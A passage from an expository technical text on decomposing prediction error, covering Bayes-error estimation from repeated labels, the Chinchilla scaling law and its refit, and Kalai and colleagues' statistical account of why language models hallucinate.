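In their main experiment, Ahdritz and colleagues trained a network on 45,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, then used half of CIFAR-10H for calibration and half for testing. They sorted the photographs into 100 groups by the most probable class and ten bands of its probability. The average entropy of the human labels was 0.17. The error in the model's estimate of this entropy fell as k rose, with a clear improvement beyond k = 2. With ten classes, 5,000 calibration photographs are fewer than the formula requires, even for a single group and k = 2, so the evidence for these estimates comes from comparing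 them with the test labels.

The photographs with the highest share of epistemic uncertainty showed objects from odd angles or in close crops, and people identified them easily. Those with the highest share of aleatoric uncertainty were mostly poor or ambiguous pictures. A few, including one of a cat in someone's arms, looked clear, but the annotators had still disagreed about them.

### Estimating the best achievable error

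With enough labels per input, we can estimate the Bayes error without a model. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposes averaging min(c, 1 − c) over the inputs, where c is the probability that an input's label is positive. The calculation does not use the inputs, so a hospital could share the probabilities and keep the scans private.

In practice c is often the share of positive labels among m labels, which makes the estimate too low on average. If a scan is equally likely to be labelled positive or negative, two labels agree half the time. The formula then gives an error of 0, so the average estimate is 0.25 instead of 0.5. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that this bias shrinks like 1/m where the true probability is well away from 0.5, and like 1/√m at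 worst.

For a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 50 labels per photograph, their bound on the bias is 0.00276, compared with 0.557 from the earlier analysis. Even the new bound has no practical value here. It assumes that the Bayes error is at most 0.0005, the test error of a large vision model. Since the estimate of the Bayes error is never negative, that assumption already means it cannot be too low by more than 0.0005.

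More seriously, the extra labels may come from a different process than the original labels. The people who labelled CIFAR-10H saw images of 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the originals came largely from web searches for the full-size pictures. The small images caused more disagreement, so the estimated Bayes error was higher than the vision model's test error.

Ushio and colleagues correct for this with one label per photograph from the original process. They use isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing function of the shares that best fits these labels. The corrected estimate converges to the Bayes error if the shares rank the photographs in the right order. Calibration alone is not enough, because a forecast of 0.5 for every joint is calibrated but would give an estimate of 0.5 when the true Bayes error is 0.1.

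*Evaluating Bayes Error Estimators on Real-World Datasets with FeeBee* (Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues, 2021) compares such estimates when the true Bayes error is unknown by adding known amounts of label noise and checking whether each estimate changes as it should. For example, flipping a tenth of the labels in a two-class problem changes the Bayes error from L to 0.1 + 0.8L. Isotonic regression and Platt scaling were among the best methods by this test on most of the six datasets that Ushio and colleagues tried.

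### When repeated labels are not independent

All of these methods require labels that are independent given the input. Suppose every scan is ambiguous, but the second doctor reads the first one's notes and copies the label 30 per cent of the time. They then agree on 65 per cent of scans, and the formula gives a variance of 0.075 when the true figure is zero. The analyst would mistake noise for a flaw in the model. In the extreme case, she has one label per scan and enters it twice. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025), which extends pair prediction to regression, proves that a model trained on such duplicates can estimate only the total uncertainty.

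Experts can also make the same mistakes without copying, for instance because they trained together. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) models this by letting similar experts share a source of noise, and its experiments include 20,426 expert predictions about 1,560 images.

Two labels may also share a cause that the model's inputs omit. In another experiment, Johnson and colleagues trained a model to imitate experts crossing a frozen lake. The experts always knew which patch of ice was unsafe, but the model's inputs showed it only half the time. Both demonstrations in a pair had the patch in the same place, so the model's uncertainty about its location appeared as epistemic variance. The model could use that variance to reject routes across the lake when the patch was hidden. However, if the recorded inputs are fixed, the same uncertainty is part of the Bayes risk.

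The factory would face this choice if it recorded only its bolts. Two joints with the same bolt supplier and the same nut supplier have the same outcome 82 per cent of the time. If the factory chose each nut afresh, the figure would be 50 per cent. Only pairs with nuts chosen afresh measure noise given the recorded input.

For many questions, no second label exists. A patient's broken bone, for example, heals only once. Several doctors can predict from a scan how it will heal, but their agreement is evidence about what doctors say, and they may all be wrong about the outcome. Ahdritz and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their method and argue that it is inherent in the task. Repeated labels are easiest to obtain when a small model learns to imitate a large one, because the large model can answer the same question any number of times. The label noise is then the randomness in the large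 model's answers.

### Without repeated labels

An analyst with one outcome per input can assume that f* is smooth and treat nearby inputs as approximate repeats. Devroye and colleagues estimate the Bayes risk by pairing each case with a near neighbour, using every case as a partner exactly once, and taking half the average squared difference between the paired outcomes. If the outcomes are bounded and f* has limited steepness, the estimate's error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n with three or four input variables, and n^(−2/d) with d variables, for d of five or more. With 20 variables, a thousand times as much data only halves the bound on the error.

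She can also try richer hypothesis spaces. The lowest risk she finds on fresh data is an upper bound on the Bayes risk, apart from sampling error. If a richer model has lower risk than her current one, at least the difference was avoidable. If it does no better, the remaining loss may still not all be noise, because she may have added the wrong term, such as x³ instead of x².

Choosing features one at a time can mislead her in the same way. Devroye and colleagues give an example with three features in which the two that predict best alone form the worst pair, with a minimum squared error of 0.157. The best pair has an error of 0.039 and consists of the two features that predict worst alone.

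Even after finding the parabola, the analyst cannot show that the remaining 0.04 is noise if each input has only one outcome, because a sufficiently jagged curve would pass through every point.

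## Language models: scaling laws and the limits of short context

Ordinary text also has one outcome per input. A language model predicts how a passage continues, and almost every passage longer than a few words occurs only once in its training text. Researchers can't measure the noise by counting how often each word follows a given passage, so they estimate it by training models of many sizes and extrapolating.

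### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input x is the text so far, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the example "I really like chocolate". If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 0.2 after the first three words, its log loss on that token is −ln 0.2 = 1.61 nats. Training minimises the average loss over all tokens, which researchers call cross-entropy or log-perplexity. An average loss of 1.94 nats corresponds to a perplexity of e^1.94 ≈ 7, the same as choosing evenly among seven tokens.

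Log loss is strictly proper, so f*(x) is the true distribution of the next token given the text so far. The Bayes risk is the average entropy of that distribution. It is above zero whenever a writer could have continued in more than one way.

### The Chinchilla law

In 2022, researchers at DeepMind asked how to divide a fixed computing budget between a larger model and more text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

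L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The formula has three terms because it comes from the risk decomposition. Here, H is the set of all transformers (the standard type of network for language) with N parameters, so a larger N means a larger H.

- E is the Bayes risk, which they write "should correspond to the entropy of natural text".
- A/N^α is the approximation error, because even the best transformer of size N predicts less well than f*.
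- B/D^β combines estimation and optimisation error. The text is finite, and training goes through it about once, which is too little to reach ĥ.

A single pass also makes the risk easy to measure. Nearly every token is new to the model when training reaches it, so the average training loss estimates the loss on new text.

The published coefficients are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. Hoffmann and colleagues tested their conclusions by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla the formula gives

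L = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16 ≈ 1.94

Gopher, an earlier model, used about as much computation as Chinchilla but had 280 billion parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Under the formula, Gopher's approximation error is 0.03 nats lower than Chinchilla's, but the formula's last term is 0.09 nats higher for Gopher. Chinchilla did predict better than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text in a public collection.

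With unlimited text, a model of Chinchilla's size would level off at about 1.77, just as the straight line levelled off at 0.129.

### Refitting the curve

The scaling law is itself a predictor fitted to a sample, and its fit had an optimisation error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 usable data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the original charts. When they fitted the same formula to these points, they got different coefficients:

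| | E | Approximation error | Estimation and optimisation error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, original fit | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Chinchilla, refit | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| Gopher, original fit | 1.69 | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Gopher, refit | 1.82 | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |

They traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann and colleagues had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the last term by about 13 per cent for a typical dataset. They had also averaged the fitting loss over the data points instead of summing it, and the smaller numbers made their optimiser stop too early. The early stopping also explains their confidence intervals, which were so narrow that they would have needed about 600,000 training runs. The original formula implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refit implies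 about 20, the ratio Chinchilla used.

The two fits' estimates of total loss differ by less than 0.04 nats for either model, but their estimates of E differ by 0.13 nats, which is more than the whole approximation error. Even in the refit, E has a standard error of 0.03, calculated on the assumption that the formula has the right functional form.

### What the intercept measures

E is the value that the fitted loss curve approaches as N and D grow without limit, and no model in the sample had a loss close to it. E equals the Bayes risk only if every other part of the loss shrinks to zero in that limit.

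The straight-line example shows how this can fail. Its risk was about 0.129 + 0.309/n, so an analyst who extrapolated from larger samples would find an intercept of 0.129, although the noise was only 0.04. Enlarging H might not help, since adding x³, x⁵ and further odd powers would leave the intercept at 0.129. Similarly, any error that larger transformers and more text do not reduce becomes part of E.

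The formula also assumes that the last term does not depend on N, whereas in the earlier examples estimation error usually grew with H. Hoffmann and colleagues justify leaving N out by citing convergence rates for gradient methods that do not depend on the number of parameters. *Skaling* (2026) compares their formula with one in which N and D interact. On one large collection of runs, the interacting version cut the error in extrapolating to larger models from 1.48 to 0.47, and in extrapolating to more data from 1.98 to 0.88, but it was only slightly better for the furthest extrapolations (2.32 against 2.46). If N and D do interact, the loss does not split neatly into a part due to model size and a part due to data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula describes the original runs well but predicts held-out models less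 accurately as the gap in compute grows.

Even a perfect estimate of E would not be the entropy of text in general, because that entropy depends on several choices:

- **The text.** Chinchilla's loss was 0.34 bits per byte on computer code, 0.67 on web pages and 1.03 on chat logs. These losses are only upper bounds on the entropy of each kind of text, but a different mixture would clearly give a different E.
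- **The tokens.** Suppose a model loses 0.5 nats per character. If its tokens average four characters, it loses 2 nats per token, and if they average five, it loses 2.5, although it predicts the text equally well.
- **The context.** The entropy of the next token given the last 4,000 tokens is at most its entropy given the last 2,000. If a model can see only a fixed stretch of text, anything that depends on earlier text is noise relative to that input, like the loosening of joints when the factory had no record of its nuts.

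Authors still commonly describe E as the entropy of natural text, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) does.

### Other recipes

A scaling law describes one type of network, trained in one way on one mixture of text. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fits the same formula to models that produce text by refining many tokens at once instead of adding one at a time. For a given amount of compute, these models do best with 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as is optimal under Chinchilla's law.

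Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured how much pretraining recipes improved between 2019 and 2025. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year and trained small models on combinations of the two. The improvement in data raised performance as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would, and the improvement in models as much as a 3.7-fold increase. They scored the models on multiple-choice tests and similar benchmarks because cross-entropy does not fairly compare models trained on different text.

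OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed using such figures to compare progress between developers. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculated from OpenAI's figures that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that. A trend fitted to the earlier models would not have predicted this faster fall.

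The cause is less clear. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for this, and that the sample of code is small. The chart also plots loss against date, not N, D or compute, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from a new recipe and how much from larger models and more text. Patel and Han's experiment is better evidence about recipes, because they held compute fixed. But OpenAI's figures show that later models had a lower loss on that code, so the slow progress before 2026 was not a sign that its models were close to the code's entropy.

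### A model that sees two words

Scaling laws give the approximation error only as a fitted average over all text. For a small enough model we can find it exactly, one sentence at a time. Trigram models, which were standard in the 1980s and 1990s, predict each word from the two words before it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, consider two prompts that are equally common:

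- "She lost it and was completely out of…"
- "He lost it and was completely out of…"

The right ending is "her mind" for the "She" prompt and "his mind" for the "He" prompt. A trigram model conditions only on "out of", so it must give "her" the same probability q after both prompts. If it picks "her" with probability q and "his" otherwise, it is wrong with probability 1 − q on the "She" prompt and q on the "He" prompt, so its average error rate over the two is one half for any q.

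Training on more sentences only moves q closer to 0.5, the best value under log loss. At that value the loss at this word is still ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, and all of it is approximation error, because the full sentence determines the answer. The forecast is also calibrated, since "her" follows "out of" in half the cases, as in the factory example, where half of the joints loosened.

The figure of one half depends on the two prompts being equally common. If 70 per cent of the sentences began with "She", a model that always answered "her" would be wrong 30 per cent of the time, and a model that sampled its answer from the calibrated probabilities would be wrong 42 per cent of the time.

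A longer context removes the error only if it reaches the pronoun, which is eight words back. A model with a context of seven words does no better here than one with a context of two, but a model with a context of eight can be right every time. However, a model that simply counts what follows each context needs far more data when contexts are longer. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word contexts and 10³² possible eight-word contexts, and nearly all of the eight-word contexts never occur in any training text. Lengthening such a model's context therefore reduces approximation error but increases estimation error. Transformers can use long contexts because they don't learn about each one separately.

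Kalai and colleagues also report that when they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word letter by letter and reliably got 1. The task is hard partly because these models read the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", and not as letters. Kalai and colleagues attribute the error to a "poor model", assuming that both models had similar training data. The term applies both when a model family cannot represent the answer and when the family can but the particular model is badly fitted. This comparison does not show which is true of DeepSeek-V3.

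### From wrong answers to classification

The trigram result is a special case of a more general argument. Kalai and colleagues divide all plausible strings into valid ones and errors, and assume that the training text contains only valid ones. They then define the task of telling the two apart when half the examples are strings from the training distribution and half are errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can serve as a classifier for this task by labelling a string valid when it gives that string a probability above 1/m, where m is the number of possible errors.

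Let v be the number of valid strings, and let δ be the difference between the share of training text above this threshold and the share of the model's own output above it. The probability that the model generates an error is then at least

2 × (classification error rate) − v/m − δ

In the proof, twice the classification error rate equals the fraction of errors above the threshold plus the fraction of training text at or below it.

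1. Each error above the threshold has a probability of more than 1/m, so the fraction of errors there is at most the probability that the model generates one of them.
2. The fraction of training text at or below the threshold is within δ of the probability that the model generates a string there. Such a string is either an error or one of at most v valid strings, which have a combined probability of at most v/m.

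Adding the two parts gives the result. A string is either valid or not, so the classification problem has zero Bayes risk. If a family of models contains no good classifier, the family's lowest error rate is therefore entirely approximation error, and every model in it must generate errors unless v/m or δ is large.

For prompts with exactly one right answer among C choices, Kalai and colleagues prove a version without the last two terms, in which the model's probability of error is at least 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest classification error rate in its family. For the trigram, C is 2, and its classifier gives the same output for "her mind" whether it follows "She" or "He". The lowest classification error rate is therefore one half, and the bound is 2 × ½ × ½ = ½.

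### Facts that appear once

A model can have enough context and a large enough H and still get a person's birthday wrong. It can't work out the date from patterns in the text, so the date itself must appear in the training text. Kalai and colleagues model such arbitrary facts by drawing the right answer to each question at random, independently of the others. The training text gives either that answer or "I don't know".

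Their bound uses the *singleton rate*, the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples. Suppose ten statements give birthdays: four give Ana's, three give Ben's, and one each gives Chloe's, Dev's and Emma's. The singleton rate is 3/10. If we remove each statement in turn, only Chloe, Dev and Emma are missing from the remaining nine, so about 30 per cent of new statements should concern someone whose birthday the model has never seen. Alan Turing devised this estimate of the probability of unseen cases.

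The errors therefore mostly concern people who are missing from the text, not those who appear once. A calibrated model gives a date about as often as the training text does, and for an unseen person the date is nearly always wrong. With s for the singleton rate, n for the number of training examples and m now for the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, the theorem states that, with probability at least 99 per cent, the error rate is at least

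s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that if 20 per cent of birthday facts appear once, we should expect a base model, which has learned only to predict text, to be wrong on at least 20 per cent of them. That is roughly right for very large samples. With m = 364 and δ = 0, the formula gives a minimum error rate of 18 per cent for 100 million examples and 8 per cent for a million. For 10,000 examples the result is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated method has an error rate close to s in large samples, so the bound cannot be much higher.

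| | Pronoun, trigram model | Birthday of an unseen person |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | Approximation error | Estimation error |
| More text of the same kind | No effect | Helps when the text gives the date |
| Longer context | Removes the error | No effect, unless the context contains the date |

The error can fall very slowly as the sample grows, as in the earlier example where a coin toss fixed the label of each whole number. If many people appear in only one obituary, more text will keep introducing new people as well as adding information about those already mentioned.

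### What the theorems assume

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors, that each fact has only one wording, and that questions in training come from the same distribution as questions in use. They acknowledge that these assumptions are unrealistic and expect real error rates to be higher when the assumptions fail.

The assumption of independent answers can also fail in a way that makes the singleton rate overstate the error. Birthdays nearly satisfy the assumption, but many facts are partly predictable from others. For example, a person's name is evidence about where they were born, so a model can often do better than a random guess about the birthplace of someone it has never read about.

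The theorems about general errors and arbitrary facts also depend on δ being small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually is for base models, because δ equals the slope of the log loss when the probabilities of all strings above the threshold are scaled by the same factor. If δ were not close to zero, a small rescaling would lower the loss, and training would probably have already made that change. But a system can avoid errors if it doesn't have to match the training text in this way. One that looked up a fixed list of questions, used a calculator for sums and otherwise answered "I don't know" would never be wrong. So the theorems do not show that every language model must make things up, and they imply little about models that developers have trained further for other goals.

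### Probabilities of words and probabilities of facts

A base model's probabilities are forecasts of text. Suppose 70 per cent of the passages that describe Napoleon's height call him short, although he was about average height for his time. Then f* gives "short" a probability of about 0.7 in such a passage, and a model with a lower log loss tends to be closer to that figure. Log loss depends only on which word comes next, whether or not that word is accurate.

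The probabilities can also be spread out when only the wording is uncertain. A model that has learned that someone's birthday is 4 January might give "4 January" a probability of 0.5, "January 4" 0.3 and "the fourth of January" 0.2. The entropy is about 1 nat, all of it from the choice of wording. To get the probability of the date, we have to add up the probabilities of every way of writing it.

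A model can also have a low average loss without knowing many facts. Assigning equal probability to 365 possible birthdays gives a loss of ln 365 ≈ 5.9 nats. If one token in a thousand depended on a birthday, learning every birthday perfectly would reduce the average loss by only about 0.006 nats, far less than the uncertainty in the estimates of E.

Developers usually train a base model further with reinforcement learning to answer questions and carry out tasks. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss figures describe only the base model. Kalai and colleagues reproduce an OpenAI chart in which GPT-4's probabilities for multiple-choice answers were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Multiple choice suits this comparison because each answer is a single letter, so the wording cannot vary.

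"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes hallucination partly to how developers score models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks it examines give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess is never worse than admitting ignorance, however unlikely it is to be right. The paper proposes telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the paper misprints it as 2), so an answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, while "I don't know" scores zero. To follow this rule, a model must estimate the probability that its answer is true, which can differ from the probability it assigns to the answer's wording.
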